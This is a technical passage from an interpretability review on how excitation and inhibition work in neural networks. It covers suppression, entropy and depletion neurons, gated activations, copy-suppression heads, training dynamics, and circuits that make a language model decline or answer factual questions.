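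Comparisons with the brain also require care. A negative weight in a model of a V4 neuron connects the modeled neuron to an AlexNet unit, which has no counterpart among the monkey's cells. Real neurons can also signal inhibition in a way that ReLU units cannot. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) studied images that V4 neurons prefer and "anti-preferred" images, which reduce their responses. A neuron that normally fires at a moderate rate can fire more for preferred images and less for anti-preferred ones, whereas a ReLU unit at zero cannot go lower. Gondur and colleagues suggest that this seemingly doubles the number of features a group of V4 neurons can distinguish.

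To test whether inhibitory cells carry the background, researchers need to know which cells are inhibitory. Su and El-Shamayleh (2026) developed a method for V4 that uses viruses to make either excitatory or inhibitory neurons sensitive to light, so that researchers can identify cells of each type and record their responses to shapes. Combining this method with the background-clearing test would show whether inhibitory cells become less active as the neuron's response rises.

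Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce do not claim that their positive and negative weights correspond to excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and note that this comparison would need networks that strictly obey Dale's principle. Their main results cover 100 of the 1,000 categories because of the computing time required, and they think a larger and more varied set than 160 images might improve the neuron models. They also leave open exactly how the roles of positive and negative weights differ, since the distinctions between object and background, shape and texture, and coarse and fine detail overlap in most photographs.

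## Which neurons in language models promote or suppress words?

A language model has one logit for each token in its vocabulary, whereas an image classifier's output units stand for categories. An MLP neuron can affect all of these logits through the output vector it adds to the residual stream. The weights determine which words the neuron can promote or suppress, and its activation on a given input determines whether it does so and in which direction.

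### From an output vector to a list of words

Researchers call the matrix that turns the stream into logits the unembedding matrix, **W**_U. It holds one vector **u** for each word. Multiplying it by a neuron's output vector **w**_out gives one number per word, **w**_out · **u**. For a neuron with activation *a*, the earlier formula for a direct effect, with zero ablation, becomes

*a* (**w**_out · **u**) / σ

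Suppose **w**_out is (2, −1) and the vectors for "1970", "cat" and an opening bracket are (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−1, 1). Their dot products with **w**_out are 2, 0 and −3. With an activation of 0.5 and a normalization factor σ of 2, the neuron raises the logit of "1970" by 0.5, leaves the logit of "cat" unchanged and lowers the logit of the bracket by 0.75.

A real model has tens of thousands of words, so almost every neuron raises some logits and lowers others. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that affect a small group of related words much more than the rest. They did this by measuring the shape of the distribution of effects. If *e* is the effect on a word, μ the average effect over the vocabulary and *s* the standard deviation, then

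skew = average of ((*e* − μ)/*s*)³

kurtosis = average of ((*e* − μ)/*s*)⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few words have effects far from the average, and skew shows whether those effects lie above or below it. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The table gives the values for a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

| Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
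| +1 for 10 words, 0 for the rest | 0.0099 | +9.8 | 98 | Prediction |
| −1 for 10 words, 0 for the rest | 0.0099 | −9.8 | 98 | Suppression |
| +1 for 500 words, −1 for the other 500 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 | None of these |

Both measures subtract the average first, so adding the same constant to all of a neuron's effects doesn't change either measure. This avoids the problem that such a constant causes for the Dale index in the output layer.

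Gurnee and colleagues found clear examples of all three types in GPT-2 medium. One prediction neuron raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't.

Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next word belongs to the group they suppress. Someone who looked only at the activations of a neuron that suppresses years might wrongly conclude that it predicts them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons are active when a word is plausible but not certain. Many prediction and suppression neurons affect the same group of words, so their combined effect could give a better estimate than any one neuron. This estimate would be integrative, in the sense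 that no single neuron determines it.

### Neurons that change confidence instead

Some neurons with large output weights have almost no direct effect on any word. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it would be surprising if these had no purpose. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, a neuron in the last layer had the fifteenth-largest weights in the model but the smallest variance in its logit effects.

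Gurnee and colleagues found that the neuron acts through the final normalization. It adds a large vector to the stream in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. This increases σ, and dividing by a larger σ moves all the logits closer together. Suppose two words have logits of 2 and 1, giving them probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent. If the neuron doubles σ, the logits become 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 62 and 38 per cent. The order of the words stays the same, but the model is less confident. Entropy measures this uncertainty, so Gurnee and colleagues called the unit an entropy neuron.

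To test the explanation, they set the neuron's activation to a series of fixed values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased σ and the entropy, while the rank of the correct word hardly changed. In some cases, however, a higher activation of the entropy neuron reduced the entropy. They also found a neuron in the preceding layer that adds almost the opposite vector and lowers the entropy. Because they set the activations artificially, the experiment does not show that the model normally uses these neurons to regulate its confidence.

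The usual formula for the direct effect holds σ at its intact value, so it would give an entropy neuron an effect of nearly zero. Detecting the neuron's influence requires letting σ change. "Excitatory" and "inhibitory" describe such a neuron poorly, because it lowers the probabilities of likely words and raises those of unlikely ones, whatever the words are.

### Where these neurons are

Gurnee and colleagues measured kurtosis and skew in every layer of five copies of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different random weights. Prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. All five copies showed this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters largely did too.

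Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, fitted this pattern into a broader account of how a model processes text. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which still kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy. The first layer was an exception, since removing it was catastrophic. Based on these and other measurements, they proposed four stages:

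1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The following layers build up features of the text but make little progress towards the next word.
3. From about halfway, prediction neurons appear and the model turns the features into candidate words.
4. In the last layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the model removes features that would add noise to the prediction.

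The evidence for suppression neurons' role in the fourth stage is indirect. The model's intermediate predictions become more certain at about the depth where these neurons become common, but other components in the same layers could be responsible. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis and note that their boundaries are fuzzy.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines newer models that pass the stream through the same block of layers several times before predicting a word. Most of the models studied end with a few layers, called the coda, that run only once and contain most of the prediction and suppression neurons. The model Ouro has no coda, and its prediction and suppression neurons are in the repeated block, where they can act on every pass.

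In Ouro, the first layers of each later pass seem to undo part of the previous prediction. Blayney and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to read answers from the residual stream after each layer, and found that the answers' accuracy fell and then rose again within a later pass. This makes sense if the early layers turn candidate words back into more general features. The location of word-promoting neurons therefore depends on where the model converts features into words, which can happen more than once.

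### Most neurons have little direct effect on words

Every MLP neuron has a list of word effects, but for most neurons nothing in the list stands out. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* applied the categories from Gurnee and colleagues to OLMo-7B and found that 349,521 of its 352,256 neurons, more than 99 per cent, fitted none of them.

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, directly measured the effect of every neuron in three copies of the largest transformer they trained, which has 405 million parameters and ordinary GELU neurons. They counted a neuron as affecting words if it changed the logits by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest. Only about one in twelve neurons did, and five in six of these were in the last quarter of the layers.

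About 70% of neurons fell short of this cutoff and acted mainly on neurons in later layers. The effect of a neuron's output also faded with depth, to about 60% of what Oh and colleagues would expect after four layers if the residual stream simply carried it forward, and to about 20% after twelve. A neuron in the middle of the network may still influence the next word, but a list of words calculated from its output vector can leave out most of how it does so.

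A neuron with a clear effect on words may still affect several unrelated groups of them. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's output vector into parts called channels, each promoting its own set of words. Removing one channel reduced the frequency of its words by 87 to 90 per cent. Removing a different channel of the same neuron increased the frequency of those same words by 14 to 24 per cent, possibly because they had less competition from other words. A label such as "promotes words about dates" could therefore describe only one of a neuron's channels.

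### What a neuron does to the direction it detects

We can describe neurons that act on later layers by comparing each neuron's output vector with its input weights instead of with the vocabulary. A neuron responds to certain directions in the residual stream. It adds more of what it detected if its output vector points the same way as its input weights, and removes some if the two point in opposite directions.

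The cosine similarity between **w**_in and **w**_out measures this relationship. *Understanding Gated Neurons* calls a neuron an enrichment neuron if the cosine is above 0.5 and a depletion neuron if it is below −0.5. In a gated neuron, **w**_in is the weight vector for the linear input, and a second vector, **w**_gate, determines the gate. If **w**_gate points in a direction unrelated to **w**_in, the neuron is a *conditional* enrichment or *conditional* depletion neuron, because whether it changes the **w**_in direction depends on the **w**_gate direction. The remaining neurons write either along **w**_gate or in a direction unrelated to both **w**_in and **w**_gate.

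In all 12 models compared, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, the median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they detected, rising to half in some early-middle layers. More than 80 per cent of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons were less common and appeared mainly in the last few layers.

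The change with depth resembles the stages that Lad and colleagues proposed, with enrichment while the model builds features and depletion while it removes them. It is tempting to equate depletion with suppression, since both become more common near the output, but they are different. Depletion lowers the strength of a direction that the neuron detects, while suppression lowers a word's logit. Suppose the word "cat" has the vector (1, 0), and consider ReLU neurons with various weights:

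| **w**_in | **w**_out | Cosine | Effect on the detected direction | Effect on "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | +1 | Enrichment | Promotes |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | Depletion | Suppresses |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | Depletion | Promotes |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | +1 | Enrichment | Suppresses |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | Neither | Suppresses |

The third neuron is active when the stream points away from "cat", and it promotes the word by reducing that opposition. A conditional depletion neuron in OLMo-7B appears to do this for "these". Its input weights detect that "these" is missing from the current prediction while words such as "today" and "nowadays" are present. The neuron then promotes "these", perhaps because "these days" would fit. In the middle layers, the direction that a neuron depletes may not correspond to any word.

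The cosine also avoids the sign ambiguity of gated neurons, since reversing **w**_in and **w**_out together does not change it. The same reversal flips the sign of the skew, so a "prediction" neuron becomes a "suppression" neuron even though the model's output stays the same. Kurtosis can still identify a gated neuron that affects a small group of words, but we also need the sign of its activation to tell whether it promotes or suppresses them.

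### One gated neuron, both effects

A SwiGLU neuron adds SiLU(*x*_gate) · *x*_in · **w**_out to the residual stream, where SiLU(*z*) = *z*/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). With a gate input of 2, SiLU gives about 1.76. A linear input of +1.5 then adds 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64 times the output vector, and a linear input of −1.5 subtracts the same amount. If the dot product of **w**_out and a word's vector is 0.5 and σ is 1, the positive input raises the word's logit by 1.32 and the negative input lowers it by the same amount.

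Because SiLU dips below zero, the neuron still has some effect when its gate is closed, meaning that the gate input is negative. With a gate input of −1, SiLU gives about −0.27, which reverses both results:

| Gate input | Linear input | Multiple of **w**_out | Change in the word's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.5 | +2.64 | +1.32 |
| +2 | −1.5 | −2.64 | −1.32 |
| −1 | +1.5 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| −1 | −1.5 | +0.40 | +0.20 |

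The output weights are the same in all four rows. This neuron promotes the word when its two inputs have the same sign and suppresses it when they have opposite signs.

Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built *GLUScope*, a tool that shows text examples for each of the four combinations separately. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded how often each combination occurred for every neuron. One of their examples is a depletion neuron in the last layer. Its output vector points towards "again", and both of its input vectors point away from that word.

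Because the two input vectors are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate and linear inputs to have the same sign most of the time, which would promote "again". But 67.7 per cent of the activations combined a positive gate with a negative linear input, which suppresses the word. The strongest examples usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". The neuron may be preventing the model from choosing "again" where a similar adverb fits better.

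Both inputs were negative in 17.34 per cent of cases, and the neuron then promoted "again". The strongest of these activations often occurred where "again" was the correct next word or a plausible one, such as after "once". These activations reached only 1.58, while the suppressing activations reached −5.12. A list of the neuron's strongest activations would therefore have left out the cases that were easiest to understand. These cases also show that a depletion neuron can reinforce the direction it normally reduces.

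Ablation can show that such small values matter, which text examples alone can't. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), Kong and colleagues set only the negative sums of a small group of neurons to zero, and the models became worse at grammar. In *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), Dam and Gopalakrishnan also cite tests on neurons whose output vectors oppose their input vectors, which found strong effects when the gates were negative. Researchers who treat SiLU as ReLU would set these values to zero and miss the effects.

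### Enrichment neurons that subtract

Dam and Gopalakrishnan calculated what these small negative values add up to across a whole layer. They call a neuron strengthening if its output vector points at least partly along its linear input vector, and weakening if the output vector points against the input vector. For example, a neuron with **w**_in = **w**_out = (1, 0) is strengthening. If the stream's component in that direction is 1.5, the neuron adds 2.64 when its gate input is 2, raising the component to 4.14, but subtracts 0.40 when its gate input is −1, lowering the component to 1.10.

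In the ten gated models studied, 62 to 83 per cent of the gates were closed at a given token, and 53 to 91 per cent of the neurons in the middle layers were strengthening. A typical neuron in these layers therefore has weights that suggest excitation, but its gate is closed, so it slightly inhibits what it detects. One such neuron has little influence, but together they shrink a newly added direction by 15 to 46 per cent on average. The effect varies widely, and between a fifth and a third of directions become stronger instead.

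This offers a simpler explanation for why each layer partly opposes the layer before it. Patrawala and colleagues had suggested that each layer proposes features and the next rejects the inappropriate ones. If so, a layer should oppose the previous layer's output at its own token more strongly than the previous layer's output at a different token. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared the two and found that, in all ten models, the layer opposed the output at its own token slightly less.

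They also tested the explanation by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of SiLU. The average cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, but only to −0.170 after the same training with SiLU unchanged. Results were similar for Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the negative part made both models worse at predicting text, by 0.165 and 0.341 nats, so it may be useful, or the models may have needed longer to adapt. The test compared whole directions, so it doesn't rule out selective rejection of some individual features.

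In models without gates, the weights have the opposite pattern. Oh and colleagues found that 83.2 per cent of the neurons in their largest GELU model had output vectors pointing against the direction they respond to, up from half before training. The signs of the strongest cases appeared within the first few per cent of training, but did not appear in small models trained on the same words in random order. Reversing the output vectors of the opposing neurons made the model favour common words, so their direction matters for prediction.

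Depletion neurons also appear at different depths in gated and ungated models. In GPT-2, which has no gates, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights were mostly in the first quarter of the network. In the gated models, depletion neurons are mainly near the end. A negative cosine between these weights therefore can't be interpreted the same way in both kinds of model, since closed gates can turn enrichment into subtraction.

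### How many neurons does a behaviour need?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons can be a useful unit for explaining what a model does, even if most have small effects that depend on the context. Such effects are one reason many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, but Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. On a test of whether a verb agrees with its subject, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's answer.

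Other behaviours seem to need even fewer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines a group of six neurons labelled "an + vowel". In the six layers that contain them, the experiment removed every other MLP neuron except those that are always active. It then tested all 64 combinations of the six, measuring how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model, where 0 means no change:

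| Neurons kept from the group | Change in the predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| The strongest neuron only | 0.68 |
| The strongest neuron and one other | 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

One neuron was enough to restore most of the behaviour, but removing only that neuron from the full group barely changed the predictions because the others could largely replace it.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests models on two-step questions. For example, to answer a question about the main character of *The Lion King*, a model first has to identify Simba. The test copies the activations of twelve neurons from a run with only the first question into a run with the full question. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, this changed the preferred answer to the intermediate one, such as "Simba", in 10 of 11 cases. In Gemma-3-1B, it did so in 8 of 10. Copying the activations of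 twelve random neurons never had this effect. The original twelve were chosen because they weakened the correct answer most, so the result shows that small groups of neurons can redirect a model, but not that these neurons normally carry out the whole calculation.

Some behaviours depend on many neurons rather than a small group. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) looks at induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Removing the 100 neurons most strongly connected to these heads reduced the heads' benefit by less than 1 per cent in both models tested. In GPT-2, removing the top 1,000, or 2.7 per cent of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random groups of the same size. The heads depended on hundreds of MLP neurons, but they depended more on other attention heads.

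*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers it unsettled whether neurons are an adequate basis for explaining language models. Part of the disagreement is about how to test them, because a group of neurons may be able to steer an answer that the model can also produce without them. The paper therefore requires that removing a group change the prediction, and compares the result with removing the same number of components at random. Redundancy also matters for the "an + vowel" neurons, which show that a neuron can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary.

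### An early case: training against toxic language

The same difficulty arose when researchers tried to explain how training makes a model less toxic. One method, direct preference optimization, trains a model to favour the better of two responses. An early explanation was that this training mainly dampens toxic neurons, whose output vectors promote insults and other offensive language.

In *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much each neuron moved the residual stream along a direction associated with toxicity, before and after DPO training. Dampening the toxic neurons accounted for only 31.8 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. Most of the rest came from other neurons that pushed against toxicity.

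Removing the toxic neurons would not have the same effect as training. Suppose, for example, that these neurons add 4 to the toxic direction before training and 3 afterwards, while the contribution of all other neurons falls from 0 to −2. The total falls from 4 to 1, but the toxic neurons account for only a third of that change. Removing them from the original model would bring the total to 0 and would not show the inhibition that training added in other neurons.

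## How do circuits hold back a competing answer?

An MLP neuron works on one position at a time, but the reason to hold a word back often lies earlier in the text. In a list of cities, for example, the model should hold back the cities already listed. Only attention can bring information about earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next one. Attention weights are never negative, so a head can't use them to subtract a word, but it can inhibit in two other ways.

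### How attention subtracts

An attention head multiplies what it reads at each position by two matrices, whose product is **W**_OV. If **x**ⱼ is the residual stream at position *j* and αⱼ is the attention weight for that position, the head's direct effect on the logit of word *t* is

Σⱼ αⱼ (**W**_OV **x**ⱼ) · **u**ₜ / σ

The weights αⱼ are zero or more, but the dot product can have either sign. If σ is 1 and a head attends to "John" with a weight of 0.8, a dot product of −5 for "John" lowers its logit by 4. Because the dot product is negative, more attention to the name increases the inhibition.

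A head can also change where a later head attends. The later head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query and each key gives that position a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. An earlier head can write a vector into the residual stream that changes the query and lowers the score of one position.

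Suppose a head that copies names gives "Mary" and "John" a score of 2 each, so it attends to them equally, and adds four times its attention weight to each name's logit. If an earlier head lowers the score for "John" by 3, the weights become 0.95 and 0.05, and Mary's lead over John grows from 0 to 3.6. The copying head now adds less to John's logit, and it adds more to Mary's because the weights must add up to 1. Neither head directly lowers John's logit.

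### Mary and John

GPT-2 small promotes one name and holds back another when it completes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over a drink. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al.) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads and measured it as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 in the intact model.

To find the heads that act directly on this lead, they replaced what each head sends straight to the logits with its output from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The lead fell when they did this to the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer and the second is the head). It rose when they did the same to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which they called negative name movers.

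Name movers and negative name movers both attend to names, but they write in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues passed the representations of many names through each head's **W**_OV and checked whether the same name appeared among the five highest logits. It did for more than 95 per cent of names in the name movers, compared with less than 20 per cent in an average head. For the negative name movers, they first reversed the sign of the matrix, and the same name then appeared in the top five 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

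Four heads in layers 7 and 8 redirect the name movers' attention. Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. These heads attend mainly to the second "John" and write a vector that changes the name movers' queries. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from a sentence with unrelated names, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The vector carries the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect.

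This inhibition depends on repetition, so it should fail if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary again, and the model then preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They did not determine exactly how the circuit handles the longer sentences, where the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary".

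The S-inhibition heads inhibit the name movers' attention to "John". Despite their name, they are excitatory for the lead of "Mary" over "John", because replacing their output lowers that lead. The inhibition is a property of the connection between the two sets of heads, since the S-inhibition heads' output vector lowers attention only after it passes through the name movers' query and key matrices. A head with different matrices could respond to the same vector by attending to "John" more.

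The negative name movers look more like inhibitory components, since they lower the logit of almost any name they attend to. But in this task they attend to the correct name, so it is unclear why training would produce them.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of sentences about Mary and John. Their main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The head acts in three steps:

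1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, in this case "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

To test the third step, McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change each logit if it attended to a single token. For 84.70 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. The same was true in 78 per cent of cases in real text where the head attended strongly to a token.

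To test the second step, researchers gave the head a query representing a confident prediction of one token and compared the scores for all possible earlier tokens. For 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, the predicted token itself got the highest score. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input words and to predict words, so the head might just have been matching similar vectors. The match was weaker when the query represented an input token instead of a prediction, which counts against that explanation.

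These tests concern idealized inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of the head's effect on real text they could account for. They built a stripped-down version of the head that keeps only two things. It reads only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that point, and from each of these it keeps only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. The share of the effect explained is

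1 − *D*(stripped-down head) / *D*(head removed)

where *D* is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. The result was 76.9 per cent, and it rose to 88.1 per cent in the hundredth of cases where removing the head mattered most. The remaining quarter or so is unexplained, and the account does not predict exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

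Few other components fit the label "inhibitory" as well as head 10.7, because it lowers the score of almost any word it attends to. Unlike a suppression neuron, whose output weights fix which words it can lower, head 10.7 lowers different words depending on the context. It has little to suppress on text where earlier components predict no repeated word.

### How lowering the right answer can help

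Suppose an earlier head gives a repeated word a probability of 0.9 and one other word the remaining 0.1, but the repeated word is right 70 per cent of the time. A copy-suppressing head lowers the repeated word's logit by 1.35, which reduces its probability to 0.7. The table shows the loss before and after.

| Probability of the repeated word | Loss when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss |
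|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, without suppression | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.7, with suppression | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |

The head makes the prediction worse in seven cases out of ten but still lowers the average loss, because a confident mistake adds so much to the loss. A researcher who tested the head only on cases where the repeated word is right, as "Mary" always is, would conclude that it only does harm.

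McDougall and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. Head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less certain and less overconfident, while most other heads do the opposite. In a sample from the 5 per cent of cases where the head lowers the loss most, 80 per cent were examples of copy suppression. One was a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords. The correct next word was "passwords", and the head lowered the logit of a second "Adobe".

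However, negative heads may make the model less overconfident only as a side effect. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that early heads learn to copy words too readily, since a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, and that negative heads form later to correct them. The two explanations are compatible, and researchers can't tell from a single trained model which came first.

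Copy suppression also explains part of self-repair, in which later components offset an ablation. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and stop lowering it. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how much each later component's contribution to Mary's lead rose. Negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39 per cent of the total rise. Backup heads also contributed, but by attending more to a name once the name movers stop copying it.

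The two negative heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is missing, the model still strongly predicts the repeated word at head 11.10, which then suppresses it more than usual. The measured effect of removing one head therefore understates how much suppression that head normally provides.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a copy-suppressing head in a small model trained to sort lists. The head works in parallel with the copying head, so it never receives that head's output and cannot be correcting it. It attends to the same tokens and slightly adjusts the result, which suggests that opposing a copy can be useful even when there is no finished prediction to correct.

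### Copying comes first

Checkpoints saved during training can show whether suppression develops after copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked how Pythia models performed on the Mary and John task during training. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters ranked the right name above the wrong one in only 32 per cent of sentences, well below chance. Its general ability to predict text kept improving throughout this period.

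Dahiya and Blondin found a group of heads that were already copying the repeated name at this stage. Replacing these heads' outputs with their average outputs on sentences without a repeated name raised the correct name's lead by 0.80, from −0.75 to slightly above zero. When they changed the name at its first mention for these heads alone, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, so the heads were copying the name itself and not just favouring repetition.

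The head that does most to hold back "John" in the fully trained model was almost inactive at step 2,000:

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.22 |

Unlike the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, this head directly lowers the wrong name's score. Dahiya and Blondin then copied its fully trained weights into the step-2,000 model and left everything else unchanged. The right name's lead rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35 per cent of the way to its final value. The same experiment moved the lead 68 per cent of the way in a model with 410 million parameters and 41 per cent in one with 1 billion.

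The transplant is good evidence that inhibition can be a property of a single component, since one head's weights were enough to reverse the model's preference. This view has limits, because most of the remaining improvement in two of the three models had to come from elsewhere. The order of events fits the idea that suppression develops to correct naive copying, but Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether copying causes it. The data could also produce that order for other reasons.

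### The same word at different moments

A word may need suppressing at one point in a response but not at another. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct, then calculated how each layer's attention and MLP outputs changed the answers' logits.

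From the middle layers on, the models' MLPs raised the logits of all three answers at every step, including any already given. Starting at layer 28, attention lowered the first answer's logit when the model was about to give the second, and lowered the logits of both earlier answers when it was about to give the third. The MLPs in the same layers also lowered these logits.

To test how much the MLPs rely on attention to suppress earlier answers, Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to those answers and compared the MLP outputs with and without the block. They concluded that attention starts the suppression and the MLPs amplify it.

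These late layers might therefore raise the logit for "Seattle" at one step and lower it at the next, even though no weight has changed. The direction of the effect depends on the context, which changes what attention can find in the text. Anyone labeling one of these layers would have to specify whether the word is already in the list.

### A default answer and what turns it off

Circuits can also hold back a whole kind of reply. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a factual question. They replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder of 30 million features and drew a graph of how the active features influence one another on a given prompt.

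Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of this person. The graph for this prompt contained a group of "can't answer" features that promote such a reply. Features active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant excite this group, so it is on by default. Features for unfamiliar names excite it further.

When the prompt named Michael Jordan instead, the model answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan excited a group of "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" group. If the target is the probability of "Basketball", this is disinhibition, because the inhibited features promote a competing reply.

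Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing features in the original model. When they activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the "can't answer" features became less active and the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they pushed the same features below zero on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

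The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Strongly inhibiting them made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually declined to answer. The circuit's inhibition of the "can't answer" features seems to depend on recognizing the name, so it can occur even when the model doesn't know the answer.

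Inhibition here is a property of the connection between two groups of features. The "known answer" features inhibit the "can't answer" features, and in doing so indirectly promote a factual reply. The evidence for this connection is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

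### Does "not" suppress or build?

A model could handle negation by inhibiting the excluded answer, which seems like the obvious method, or by promoting the alternatives. To complete "A substance that is not a gas is a", it could raise the logits of all kinds of substances and then lower "gas", or it could build a representation of "not gas" that directly promotes "solid" and "liquid".

The two methods can look the same at the output. Lowering the logit for "gas" by 4 gives the same probabilities as raising every other word's logit by 4, since the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. To tell the methods apart, researchers have to look at what the model represents before it computes the logits.

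In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that early attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B move information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then carries a result to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. Disabling attention around layer 14 of Llama made its answers to negated questions much worse.

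Zhou and colleagues projected the middle layers' attention outputs onto the vocabulary and had another language model label the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring words. In more than 80 per cent of examples, at least one layer promoted a word related to the negated meaning, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "inland" for "not near the ocean". In more than 30 per cent, at least one layer lowered the score of a word related to the plain meaning, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Both patterns were most common at layer 14.

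Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models do both, but mainly build the negated meaning. The gap between 80 and 30 per cent may exaggerate the difference, because many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so a word that counts as evidence for building is easier to find. The percentages also count examples without measuring how much each process changes the answer. However, later MLP features also support the conclusion. Those that the researchers could interpret promoted words that fit the negated meaning, while the words these features suppressed mostly had no clear pattern.

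Attention in the same layer can therefore build one meaning and suppress another in a single output vector. Whether the vector excites or inhibits a word depends on the connection between them, so calling the whole layer inhibitory because it processes "not" would leave out most of what it does.

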